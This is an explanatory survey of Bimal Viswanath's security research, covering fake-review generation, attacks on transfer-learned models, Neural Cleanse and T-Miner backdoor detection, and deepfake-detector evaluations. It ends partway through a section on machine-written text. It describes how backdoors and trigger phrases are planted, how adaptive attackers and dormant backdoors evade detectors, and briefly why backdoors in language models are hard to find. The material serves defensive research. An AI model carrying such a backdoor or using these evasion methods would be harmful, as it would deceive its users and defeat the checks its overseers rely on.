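# Bimal Viswanath's research on backdoors, data poisoning and deepfakes in machine learning

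## From social networks to attacks on machine learning, 2009 to 2018

Bimal Viswanath, an associate professor of computer science at Virginia Tech, studies how attackers break machine learning systems and how people misuse such systems to harm others. His best-known work is Neural Cleanse (2019), a method he developed with six co-authors for finding hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. His own group has since studied tampered training data and the security of language models. It has also tested tools that detect deepfakes, which are text, images, audio or video that a generative model has produced or altered to pass as authentic.

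Viswanath began by researching social networks. According to his 2018 curriculum vitae, he finished his doctorate in 2016 at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Saarland University in Germany, advised by Krishna Gummadi and Alan Mislove. After a year at Nokia Bell Labs in Stuttgart, he spent about two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's SAND Lab at the University of California, Santa Barbara and the University of Chicago. He moved to Virginia Tech in 2018 and, according to his page there, was promoted to associate professor with tenure in July 2025.

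His first papers on social networks, from 2009 onwards, measured how people used Facebook, but he soon began studying abuse of these networks. One common form is the Sybil attack, in which one person runs many fake accounts. By 2010 researchers had proposed several ways of finding such accounts from the pattern of friendships alone, reasoning that an attacker can create any number of accounts but cannot make honest people befriend them. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) found that four of these schemes all in effect ranked accounts by how well they connected to a single trusted account, so members of that account's close-knit community ranked highest. This works if all honest users form one community. In many real networks they form several, with few links between them, and the schemes then struggle to distinguish honest users in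 other communities from fake accounts.

Four years later, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues studied behaviour instead of friendships in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*. They collected the "likes" of nearly 14,000 randomly chosen Facebook users and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. About five patterns were enough to describe ordinary users. The detector flagged anyone whose activity did not fit them, so it needed no labelled examples of abuse. It caught over 66% of accounts known to be fake, compromised or part of paid collusion networks, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.3% of normal users. An attacker could still escape by making each account behave normally, but would then need many more accounts to deliver the same number of likes. Viswanath's first work on neural networks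 used the same reasoning, that a defence can work by making evasion take more resources.

### Basic concepts

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which uses adjustable values called weights to turn the numbers it receives into new numbers. The last layer produces a score for every class. Developers supply training data, usually examples labeled with the correct answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the correct ones.

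Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data to change what the model does. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch of pixels or a phrase. A face recogniser with a backdoor could identify everyone correctly until somebody puts on a certain pair of glasses, so ordinary tests would show nothing wrong. Attackers often poison data to install a backdoor, but they can also do it for cruder purposes, such as making a model perform worse.

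An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. The attacker needs no access to the model's training. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one specific wrong answer, and non-targeted if any wrong answer will do. The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that produce the result the attacker wants.

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights and can calculate which small changes will have the most effect. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Companies usually keep their deployed models closed, so for a long time white-box attacks seemed somewhat theoretical.

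### Machine-written restaurant reviews

The SAND Lab's 2017 study of fake reviews concerned misuse: nobody attacks a model, and the model does the attacker's work. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, started from an existing trade. In "crowdturfing", a business pays crowds of people to post fake reviews. Earlier research had put the price at $1 to $10 per Yelp review, and hired writers tend to post in bursts, which makes their campaigns easy to spot. A program that writes reviews would remove the fee and could post at whatever pace looks natural. (The University of Chicago credited the study to Zhao and Zheng's lab as a whole; its first author was Yuanshun Yao, then a doctoral student.)

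The team trained a recurrent neural network, which handles sequences, on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews. Training took about 72 hours on one graphics card. The network learned to predict the next character of a review from the characters before it. To write a review, the program draws a character from the predicted probabilities, feeds it back in and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draws are. The probability of character k is proportional to exp(o_k / T), where o_k is the network's raw score for that character. At T = 0.1 the output was predictable and repetitive, describing food and service as "always great" several times. At T = 1.0 it was more varied and contained more mistakes.

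This process didn't tie a review to a particular restaurant, so the researchers added a second step. Their program found the food-related nouns in each generated review and replaced them with similar nouns from real reviews of the target restaurant. This could turn a review suited to a Japanese restaurant into one suited to an Italian restaurant.

Existing detectors performed badly. The researchers trained a classifier on 77 linguistic features, using human-written reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious but no machine-written ones, and tested it on a mixture of real and machine-written reviews. At T = 1.0 it caught 58.37% of the fakes, but only 18.48% of the reviews it flagged were fake. Since about 12% of the reviews in the mixture were machine-written, this implies that it also flagged roughly a third of the genuine ones. A plagiarism checker, with its threshold set to let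 95% of real reviews through, also passed 96% of the generated ones.

The team then ran 600 surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each survey showed 20 reviews of one restaurant, of which zero to five were fake. At the most convincing setting, T = 0.7, people found 16.2% of the fakes. Of the reviews they flagged, 40.6% were fake, compared with about 12.5% if they had flagged at random. Repetition made a fake easier to spot than bad spelling did. In a second round, readers rated the fakes they had taken for real at 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.28 for genuine reviews.

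The researchers proposed a defence that analyses characters rather than words. A neural network of fixed size cannot store everything about the text it learned from, so they expected the character sequences in its reviews to differ statistically from those in real ones. The defender trains one language model on known machine-written reviews and another on real reviews, then runs each suspect review through both. For each character in the review, the defender compares the probabilities the two models gave it based on the preceding text. If the model trained on machine-written reviews predicted the characters better on average, the defender classifies the review as fake.

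When trained on 120,000 examples of each kind, this method had a precision (the share of flagged reviews that are fake) above 0.98 and a recall (the share of fakes it flags) above 0.97. With only 1,000 known fakes, its F-score, which combines the two measures, was 0.80. An attacker could evade detection more often by doubling the size of the generating network from 1,024 to 2,048 units, but this reduced detection by only 2.70% and increased the attacker's training time by 435.1%.

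That cost argument has held up least well, because it assumed that attackers would have to train their own generator. Today anyone can use a large language model that someone else has paid to train. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that people now tell real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, which is about chance, and that language models do no better.

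### Attacking a student model through its teacher

The lab's next study dealt with attacks on models themselves. Few organisations have the data and computing power to train a large image classifier from scratch, so many rely on transfer learning. A developer copies all the layers of a pretrained "teacher" model except the last, adds a new final layer for the new task, and trains the resulting "student" model on a small dataset. Some or all of the copied layers can be frozen, so that their weights do not change. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), with Viswanath as third of five authors, trained a student based on a public face-recognition model using only ten photographs per person. It identified 65 people with 93.47% accuracy, while the same network without the teacher's weights did little better than guessing.

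Popular teacher models are public, so an attacker with only black-box access to a company's student model may still have white-box access to most of its layers.

Suppose the first K layers of the student are frozen copies. The attacker has a source image x and wants the student to give it the label of a target image x_t. Write T_K(x) for the numbers that the teacher produces at layer K when it receives x. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves this problem:

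minimise D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here D is the distance between the two sets of numbers at layer K, d is how different the altered image looks from the original, and P is the limit on visible change. The team calculated d with a measure of structural similarity that tracks human perception better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

The attack works because each layer in a feedforward network receives only what the previous layer passes on. If x′ and x_t produced exactly the same numbers at layer K, every later layer would receive the same input for both images and return the same output, regardless of what the student's owner had trained those layers on. In practice the match is never perfect, because the attacker may change the image only slightly, so the attack gets as close as that limit allows. For a non-targeted attack, the team tried five target images and kept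 whichever gave the closest match. Each image pair took about two minutes on one graphics card and required no trial queries to the student.

The researchers tested the attack on four student models, each built with whichever form of transfer learning gave the best accuracy.

| Student's task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
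| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Success falls as the owner retrains more layers. Retrained layers no longer compute what the teacher's layers compute, so an attacker who imitates the teacher's values there no longer matches the owner's model. The attacker is left with the earlier, still frozen layers, which respond to basic features such as lines and edges that are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one. The iris model, however, was so sensitive that almost any noise made it misclassify images, so non-targeted success stayed near 100% whichever layer the team attacked.

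All this assumes that the attacker knows which teacher the student came from. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it. For each candidate teacher, they crafted an image that makes the last copied layer output all zeros. If the student came from that teacher, its final scores then depend only on fixed offsets, which are nearly equal across classes. They measured how unequal the scores were with the Gini coefficient. Across seven students, it was no higher than 0.058 for the right teacher and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The method works only when all the copied layers are frozen, and it needs the student's full scores. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, later introduced a method that needs only the top label.

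The team also followed the public transfer-learning tutorials for three widely used tools and attacked the resulting student models. When the copied layers were frozen, targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time on the Google Cloud ML model, 99.4% on Microsoft's CNTK and 88.0% on PyTorch. Google's tutorial froze those layers by default. The researchers reported their findings to Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publishing.

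### Defences, and the limits of retraining

The defence that needed the least computation, of those Wang and colleagues tried, was to delete random pixels from each image, classify it three times and take a majority vote. On faces, this cut targeted success to 30.3% but also lowered accuracy on normal images to 91.4%. It was unusable on irises, where deleting just 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 51.93%. An attacker who knows about the deletion can also allow for it when crafting the image.

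In their preferred defence, the owner unfreezes all the student's layers and retrains it, with the added condition that its outputs at layer K must differ from the teacher's by more than a set threshold. The measure of this difference gives more weight to neurons that matter more to the next layer. For faces, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, and the model's accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%. For irises, targeted success dropped to 12.6% and accuracy rose slightly. The Gini test also failed on the retrained students. Retraining the face model took about two hours, compared with several minutes for normal student training.

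Non-targeted attacks were barely affected, though, and still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises. Targeted attacks are the danger for a face-recognition lock, since they let an intruder pass as a particular person, but any wrong answer could be dangerous for a car reading traffic signs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) addressed this weakness in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*. They added small, heavily trimmed networks, each trained to tell just two classes apart, and rejected an image if the result from any of five such networks differed from the student's. This stopped about 90% of attack images but reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

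Many owners have too little data to fine-tune every layer, the defense that the flower result might suggest. When the team reduced the face dataset from 90 to 50 images per person and unfroze two more layers, accuracy fell to 19.1%, compared with 97.69% with those layers frozen. Full fine-tuning is also not reliably safe. Targeted attacks still succeeded 87.4% of the time against a fully fine-tuned PyTorch student, probably because its training was so short and gentle that the weights barely changed. However, that model only had to distinguish ants from bees, and with two classes any misclassification counts as a successful targeted attack.

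Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, provided broader evidence using a different attack, by Rezaei and colleagues, that also needs only the teacher. Its success rate against fully fine-tuned students ranged from 14% on flowers to 89% on dog breeds. Against networks that had learned the same tasks from scratch, it succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, but those networks were usually much less accurate. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the images may have been visibly altered, unlike those in the 2018 work. Chin and colleagues also found that the attack worked less often the further a student had moved from its teacher. That supports the idea behind the neuron-distance defence. It also explains why fine-tuning alone doesn't reliably protect a student, since it starts from the teacher's weights and may not move far from them.

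## Neural Cleanse and the search for hidden backdoors, 2019 to 2026

The 2018 study dealt with attackers who exploit a clean teacher model. But a teacher model, like any network that a company downloads or pays someone else to train, can also arrive with a backdoor already in it. The company must decide whether the network is safe to use, and it has the network's weights and some correctly labelled images to test it on. The network classifies these images well, but that is little evidence that it is safe, because the company doesn't know which trigger to test for, if there is one.

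In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues, with Viswanath as fifth of seven authors, proposed a way to determine whether a model was infected with a backdoor. Earlier defences had assumed that the user already knew it was.

### How the search works

An attacker wants the trigger to work on any image, so in a backdoored model one small change is enough to move images of every class to the attacker's chosen label. In a clean model, moving every image to a single label usually requires changing much of the picture. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore use optimisation to find the smallest change that would move images to each label, then look for a label that needs a suspiciously small one. Researchers call the search for these changes trigger inversion.

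Wang and colleagues described the stamping of a trigger onto an image with this formula, applied to each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the clean image and x′ the stamped one. The pattern Δ holds the trigger's colours. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. Attackers had either replaced pixels or left them alone, but a mask that varies smoothly lets the defender use gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment that trains neural networks.

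For each possible target label y_t, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that solve this problem across the clean images:

minimise ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

The model is f, and the loss ℓ measures how far its answer is from y_t. The sum of the mask's values, |m|, measures the trigger's size. Minimising both terms together produces a small trigger that works, and λ sets the balance between size and effectiveness. The team's program adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger still made the model answer y_t on more than 99% of the images.

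Repeating the search for every label gives one candidate trigger per label. The defender then checks whether any of them is abnormally small:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Medians suit this test because a single extreme value barely changes them.

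In an invented example, a model has ten labels whose recovered triggers have sizes 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 88, 90 and 95. The median is 81 and the MAD is 7. The smallest trigger is 69 away from the median, so its index is 69 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 6.6, and the test flags it. If the attacker had used a larger trigger, so that the smallest size was 66 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would fall to about 1.4. The backdoor's label would still be the easiest to reach, but not by an unusual margin, so the test would miss it.

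A full search is slow when a model has many labels. For a face recogniser covering 1,283 people, it took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. The researchers noticed that the ranking of labels mostly settled after about ten steps, so they continued the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels, plus 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the time to 1.3 hours.

### Detection and repair

The team tested six backdoored models. They built four with BadNets, an attack that stamps a pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to the attacker's target. The trigger in these four was a white square covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the researchers who developed the Trojan Attack, in which the trigger is designed to activate particular neurons in the network.

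All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. That is a clean separation, though six models are too few to estimate an error rate. The test also flagged 23 uninfected labels in YouTube Face, the 1,283-person recogniser, and one in Trojan Square. False alarms become likelier as the number of labels grows: if trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 clean labels would fall below the cutoff by chance. (The clean version of YouTube Face produced none, however.)

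The recovered triggers did not always resemble the real ones. On the BadNets models they appeared in the right place but were somewhat smaller. For example, the search recovered a 16-pixel square on handwritten digits as a trigger of size 12. On Trojan Square, the attacker's trigger had a size of 3,481, but the search found one of size 311 in a different part of the image that activated the same backdoor.

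That difference mattered when the team tried to repair the models. They tested a filter that rejects any input that strongly activates the neurons most responsive to the recovered trigger. With the filter set to reject 5% of clean images, fewer than 1.63% of triggered images got through on the BadNets models, compared with 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan models.

Another option was pruning, which sets the output of those neurons to zero. When the researchers pruned the best layer of each BadNets model, attack success fell below 1% and accuracy dropped by less than 0.8%. Pruning failed on Trojan Square, although testing with the recovered trigger would have made the model seem nearly safe. With 30% of the neurons pruned, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

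Unlearning worked better. The owner takes a sample of clean images, stamps the recovered trigger on a fifth of them, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model on the whole sample for one epoch (one pass through the data). The table compares this with one epoch of training on clean images alone.

| Model | Labels | Attack success before repair | After clean images only | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
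| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on some models it rose. The BadNets backdoors remained almost fully effective after ordinary training, so removing them required the recovered trigger.

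### Limits the team found

Wang and colleagues also looked for ways to evade their own method. As in the invented example, it can miss a large trigger because the trigger's size falls within the range that clean labels require. On the traffic-sign model, whose images measure 32×32 pixels, detection failed once the white square was larger than 14×14. The limit varied with the task, and the method could find triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face but only 18% on handwritten digits. People notice a large patch more easily, although an attacker might find a way to disguise one.

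The outlier test also depends on most labels being clean. Once the team had infected more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels, small triggers were too common to stand out. The search still found a smaller trigger for every infected label than for any clean one. A model's owner could therefore skip the test and patch every label. When all 43 labels were infected, this reduced average attack success to 2.83%.

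A single search usually finds only one trigger, so an attacker might plant several for the same label. The researchers planted nine in the traffic-sign model, and three rounds of detection and patching reduced the success of each to below 5%. Backdoors that work only on images from certain classes are harder to deal with, because they break the assumption that images from every other class can easily be changed to get the target label. The defender can search each pair of source and target labels separately. This worked on a single pair in the handwritten-digit model, but searching every pair multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

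### Searching for trigger phrases

Neural Cleanse does not work directly on text. Its search can move a pixel 30% of the way towards another colour, but no word lies 30% of the way from "good" to "terrible", so gradient descent cannot adjust words in the same way. In *T-Miner*, Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) got around this by training a second neural network to propose trigger phrases. Viswanath was the paper's last-named author, and the work came from his group at Virginia Tech, with co-authors in Pakistan and Michigan.

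The team studied classifiers that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. In one example, inserting the word "screenplay" into a scathing film review makes a backdoored classifier label the review positive.

T-Miner's generator reads a text and produces an altered version. During training it minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 1.0 · L_R + 0.5 · L_C + 0.03 · L_div

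The reconstruction loss L_R keeps the new text close to the original. The classification loss L_C is low when the suspect classifier gives the new text the target label. The diversity loss L_div is low when the generator adds the same words to every text. A trigger is one phrase that works on every text, but without L_div the generator could find a different change for each. When the researchers removed L_div, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

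During training, the generator passes the classifier a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of a single word. These probabilities can change smoothly, which makes gradient descent possible. The team trained the generator on random strings of words from the classifier's vocabulary instead of real text, so T-Miner, unlike Neural Cleanse, can check a model when the user has no clean examples.

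After training, the program feeds 1,000 of these nonsense texts through the generator and collects the words it adds. It also tries the five most likely alternatives for each added word, in case the generator narrowly missed part of the trigger. It then keeps only the phrases that move at least 60% of a set of test texts to the target label.

Many clean text classifiers also have phrases that flip the label of almost any input, so finding one does not prove there is a backdoor. To distinguish these phrases from planted triggers, T-Miner compares their representations in the classifier's last hidden layer. It clusters them together with 1,000 random phrases that already receive the target label. Phrases that work on clean models usually fall inside a cluster, while planted triggers lie far from all the others. T-Miner flags the model if any phrase is an outlier.

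Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models covering restaurant reviews, hate speech, film reviews, news topics and fake news. The triggers were one to four words long. T-Miner missed none of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged three clean ones. The paper's overall accuracy figure of 98.75% is for the clean models alone; accuracy across all 480 models was 99.4%. All three false alarms involved restaurant reviews and phrases such as "delicious wonderful perfect". These words were so common in positive reviews that the classifiers had learned to treat them much like a trigger.

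T-Miner rarely recovered a long trigger in full. For the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", it found only "stuffed", which it combined with other words into "goto stuffed wonderful". That phrase still flipped the model's classification of 98% of the test texts, so T-Miner correctly flagged the model, but a defender trying to block the attacker's inputs would know only part of the trigger.

The team then tested T-Miner against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. When the triggers were made of very common words, T-Miner missed 25 of 150 models. In 63 of the 125 it caught, it had flagged a phrase containing no trigger words, so the correct verdict was partly luck. The researchers suggested that a defender could estimate the most common words from similar text and check them separately. T-Miner did better than might be expected on backdoors that affect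 only some classes, finding all 40 in a three-class version of the restaurant task.

### Triggers that are not patches

Neural Cleanse assumes that the same patch works on every image. Attackers have since moved to triggers that change with the image. WaNet, for example, slightly warps the whole image, so the pixels it alters depend on what the image shows. Tao, Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on four public WaNet models in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022). The anomaly indexes were between 1.03 and 1.74, too low to flag any of them.

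Tao and colleagues blamed Neural Cleanse's search more than the idea behind it. Neural Cleanse adjusts the mask and the pattern together, and because its formula multiplies them, the search often gets stuck on a solution far from the smallest. Tao and colleagues dropped the mask and adjusted each pixel directly, using a pair of curves that makes it easy for a pixel to settle at no change. On a clean ImageNet model, their method could move images from one class to another by altering 432 to 822 pixels, while Neural Cleanse needed more than 25,000 and succeeded less often. With the same cutoff of 2, the new method caught all four WaNet models, which scored 2.25 to 3.15. The models seem to have learned to respond to simple features of the warping, such as curly lines, which a small patch could imitate.

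In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues argued instead that no fixed patch can represent a trigger that changes an image's style, so the defender should look inside the network. They observed that a backdoor pushes certain neurons to similar values whatever else is in the image. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for such neurons while training a network to alter images so that they activate those neurons.

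Their results suggest that both explanations are partly true. Among 20 backdoored WaNet models trained on small photographs, two patch-based successors to Neural Cleanse detected 11 and 9, so searching for a patch can sometimes expose a warping trigger. On an attack that applies a filter to the whole image, one of those successors detected 13 models and the other none. FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 in both cases, and its average detection accuracy across the main tests was 93%. This dropped to 65% against an adaptive attacker, but evading detection also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images to 87.36%, compared with 94.34% for an ordinary BadNets model.

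Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, also found that Neural Cleanse gets stuck. On smaller models it often missed backdoors but rebuilt the trigger well when it found one. On larger models it detected backdoors but often could not rebuild the trigger accurately enough to repair the model. They proposed comparing the suspect model with a repaired copy of itself. The two models share the ordinary weaknesses that interfere with Neural Cleanse, so an input change that affects only the suspect model is more likely to be a planted trigger.

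Trigger inversion still became a leading approach. Zhu, Tang and colleagues report in *Gradient Shaping* (2024) that inversion methods won 9 of the 11 rounds of TrojAI, a US government-backed competition to identify backdoored models. But they also showed that an attacker who prepares for inversion can defeat Neural Cleanse and several of its successors, including the improved search by Tao and colleagues. Success in the competition is therefore stronger evidence that inversion works against the attacks in use at the time than that it would work against a determined attacker.

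### Neural Cleanse as a baseline

Much of the published evidence for backdoor defences has this weakness. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on such defences. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and more than 73% tested their defences on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs.

The reviewers also tested three detectors themselves, including Neural Cleanse, on poisoned models. The detectors generally caught the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. Narcissus leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled, so a person checking the training data would find no wrong labels. These results are for the three detectors as a group and come from a small number of models. AdvDoor and Narcissus rarely worked on handwritten digits, so a low detection rate there does not mean the detectors performed poorly.

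Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard point of comparison. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that stay dormant in a pretrained model until its new owner fine-tunes it on clean data. Neural Cleanse correctly passed all ten clean models but also passed all five with a dormant backdoor, as expected, since its search can only find a shortcut that already works. After fine-tuning activated the backdoors, it flagged one model in five, and for that model the attacker's label was not among the five labels it rated most suspicious.

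Reconstructing triggers, the idea behind Neural Cleanse, fared better in a more specialised method. CLIP-Inspector, published in 2026, flagged all five backdoored models that Jin and colleagues had built on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Repairing the models with the reconstructed triggers cut attack success to 2.15% and left accuracy at 95.07%. However, CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP models, and the Neural Cleanse results were for a different type of network.

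Backdoors are even harder to find in large language models. Neural Cleanse and T-Miner both start from a short list of labels and test how easily an input can be changed to produce each one, but a chatbot's output isn't limited to such a list. The attacker's goal could be a particular sentence, a flaw in a piece of code or a change of tone, and a defender who can't specify the goal has no obvious loss to minimise.

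## Deepfakes and the limits of detecting them, 2020 to 2026

Neural Cleanse and T-Miner protect people from models that an attacker has tampered with. In 2020 Viswanath's group at Virginia Tech returned to the problem in the 2017 fake-review study, which was how to detect the output of models that attackers use as tools. By then researchers had published many deepfake detectors with reported accuracy above 90%, but had mostly tested them on deepfakes made by researchers. In six papers, all with Viswanath as last author, the group examined how well such defences work on material from other sources, including material that an attacker has designed to evade them.

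### Adding disease to a patient's scan

The first paper, *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021), initially presented in 2020, described a program that takes a healthy patient's chest X-ray or retinal photograph and produces a version showing a disease of the attacker's choice. A dishonest clinic could use it to bill an insurer for unnecessary treatment. The altered image must still look like it came from the same patient, because ribs and retinal blood vessels differ from person to person and a doctor might compare the scan with an older one. The attacker must already be able to replace files in the hospital's image system.

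Jekyll is a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Public datasets rarely show the same patient with and without a disease. The team therefore trained two generators, one to add the disease and one to remove it, on scans of unrelated healthy and sick people. The generators minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

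L = λ_adv · L_adv + λ_disease · L_disease + λ_identity · L_identity + λ_cycle · L_cycle

The adversarial loss L_adv is low when the discriminator accepts the image as real, and L_disease is low when a separate classifier finds the chosen disease. L_identity compares the images using a network trained to recognise patients. L_cycle is low when adding the disease and then removing it gives back the original scan. Without the disease and identity losses, 45.2% of the X-rays meant to show an enlarged heart did so, compared with 82.8% with all four losses.

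These figures come from a second set of classifiers, which the team trained on different patients. The classifiers also found the disease in 95.7% of X-rays meant to show fluid around the lungs and in every retinal image meant to show advanced diabetic eye disease. They matched 88.4% to 95.2% of the altered images to the right patient. However, the X-ray disease classifiers were only about 80% accurate on real scans, so doctors' opinions are better evidence.

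Three physicians from different hospitals looked for enlarged hearts in a mixture of real and generated X-rays, without knowing that any were generated. At least two of the three saw the disease in 80% of the generated images and 88% of the real diseased ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers then asked which images were fake, the physicians were right 50.3% of the time on average. All three were residents in internal or general medicine, and specialist radiologists might do better.

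MesoNet, a small neural network trained on real and generated scans, did much better at first, classifying 99.4% of X-rays and 98.1% of retinal images correctly. The researchers then changed Jekyll's discriminator and retrained the generator, without using MesoNet. After that, MesoNet caught only 6% of the generated X-rays and 70% of the generated retinal images.

Defenders may also have to detect fakes without any examples from the attacker's generator, which researchers call blind detection. Mangaokar and colleagues tried a method that learns the colour statistics of real retinal images and flags anything unusual, but it was right only 60.1% of the time. Another Virginia Tech project, *NoiseScope* (2020), by Pu, Mangaokar and colleagues, specifically addressed blind detection. Cameras and GANs both leave faint, characteristic noise patterns in their images. NoiseScope removes the visible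 content from a batch of images and looks for noise patterns that several of them share, so it needs no fakes to learn from.

### Videos that internet users made

In *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues tested detectors on deepfakes that people had posted online. In February 2020 they searched YouTube, Reddit and the Chinese video site Bilibili for terms such as "deepfake" and "faceswap", and followed links to related channels. They checked by hand that each video was a deepfake, relying on the uploader's description or on visible flaws such as flickering. Excluding pornography, they collected 1,869 face-swap videos, more than 48 hours in total. Fakes made to deceive people are probably harder to detect than these.

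The videos were messier than the ones in research datasets, which usually showed a single face that was fake in every frame. Many of the internet videos were fake for only part of their length, and about 26% showed more than one face. Nearly a third ran for over 100 seconds, longer than anything in the six research datasets the team examined. DeepFaceLab, a free program, accounted for 94.2% of the YouTube videos whose descriptions named a tool, but none of the research datasets used it.

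The team tested seven published detectors. Since a video could be mostly genuine, they scored each frame by its most suspicious face and each video by its most suspicious frames. For each detector, they used the number of frames that gave it the best result.

The main measure was the F1 score, also used in the fake-review study. On an even mixture of real and fake videos, a detector that labels every video fake scores about 67%. The seven detectors scored between 66% and 77%, and Multi-Task got its 67% by labeling every video fake. CapsuleForensics scored highest, at 77%, compared with 95% on the research dataset it was trained on.

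CapsuleForensics scored 66% on a pooled sample of the six research datasets, even lower than on internet deepfakes, so the difficulty of internet deepfakes alone does not explain the poor results. Another detector, Xception, scored 100% on the dataset it was trained on and 0% on one of the others. The detectors had apparently learned the flaws of particular datasets, so they could fail on any unfamiliar one. CapsuleForensics also performed unevenly across racial groups, as labelled by software, with an average F1 score of 48% on Asian faces, 72% on white faces and 74% on Black faces.

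Pu and colleagues then tried to improve the results by retraining CapsuleForensics in two ways and testing the winner of a Facebook competition with more than 2,000 entries.

| Detector | F1 on internet videos | F1 on pooled research videos |
|---|---|---|
| CapsuleForensics, as published | 77% | 66% |
| Retrained with 50 internet deepfakes | 91% | 65% |
| Retrained with more research deepfakes | 71% | 93% |
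| Facebook competition winner | 81% | 89% |

Fifty relevant examples helped more than a larger and more varied supply of laboratory fakes. But retraining also lowered the detector's score on one research dataset from 53% to 14%. The same retraining made MesoNet worse on internet videos, possibly because the network was too small to adapt. A defender who depends on retraining must also find some of the new fakes first, and by then they are already circulating.

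### Text from commercial writing services

The group next did the same with text. For *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022), Pu, Sarwar and colleagues paid $586 for 3,000 articles from AI-Writer, ArticleForge and Kafkai, which sell machine-written text to people who want their web pages to rank higher in searches. They also collected 887 Reddit comments by an OpenAI GPT-3 bot that had chatted with users for a week before anyone noticed. They paired each set with human writing on similar subjects.

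Three of the six detectors they tested were meant for text on any subject. The other three had been trained only on news, so the team tested them only on the two services that supplied news articles. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Original test | AI-Writer | ArticleForge | Kafkai | Reddit bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Defense (general) | 88.8% | 28.8% | 19.7% | 65.9% | 14.1% |
| GLTR-GPT2 (general) | 98.5% | 1.6% | 44.1% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
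| GLTR-BERT (general) | 79.6% | 64.8% | 85.6% | 41.4% | 83.4% |
| GROVER (news) | 87.1% | 87.6% | 76.9% | – | – |
| FAST (news) | 87.0% | 94.9% | 88.5% | – | – |
| RoBERTa-Defense (news) | 86.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | – | – |

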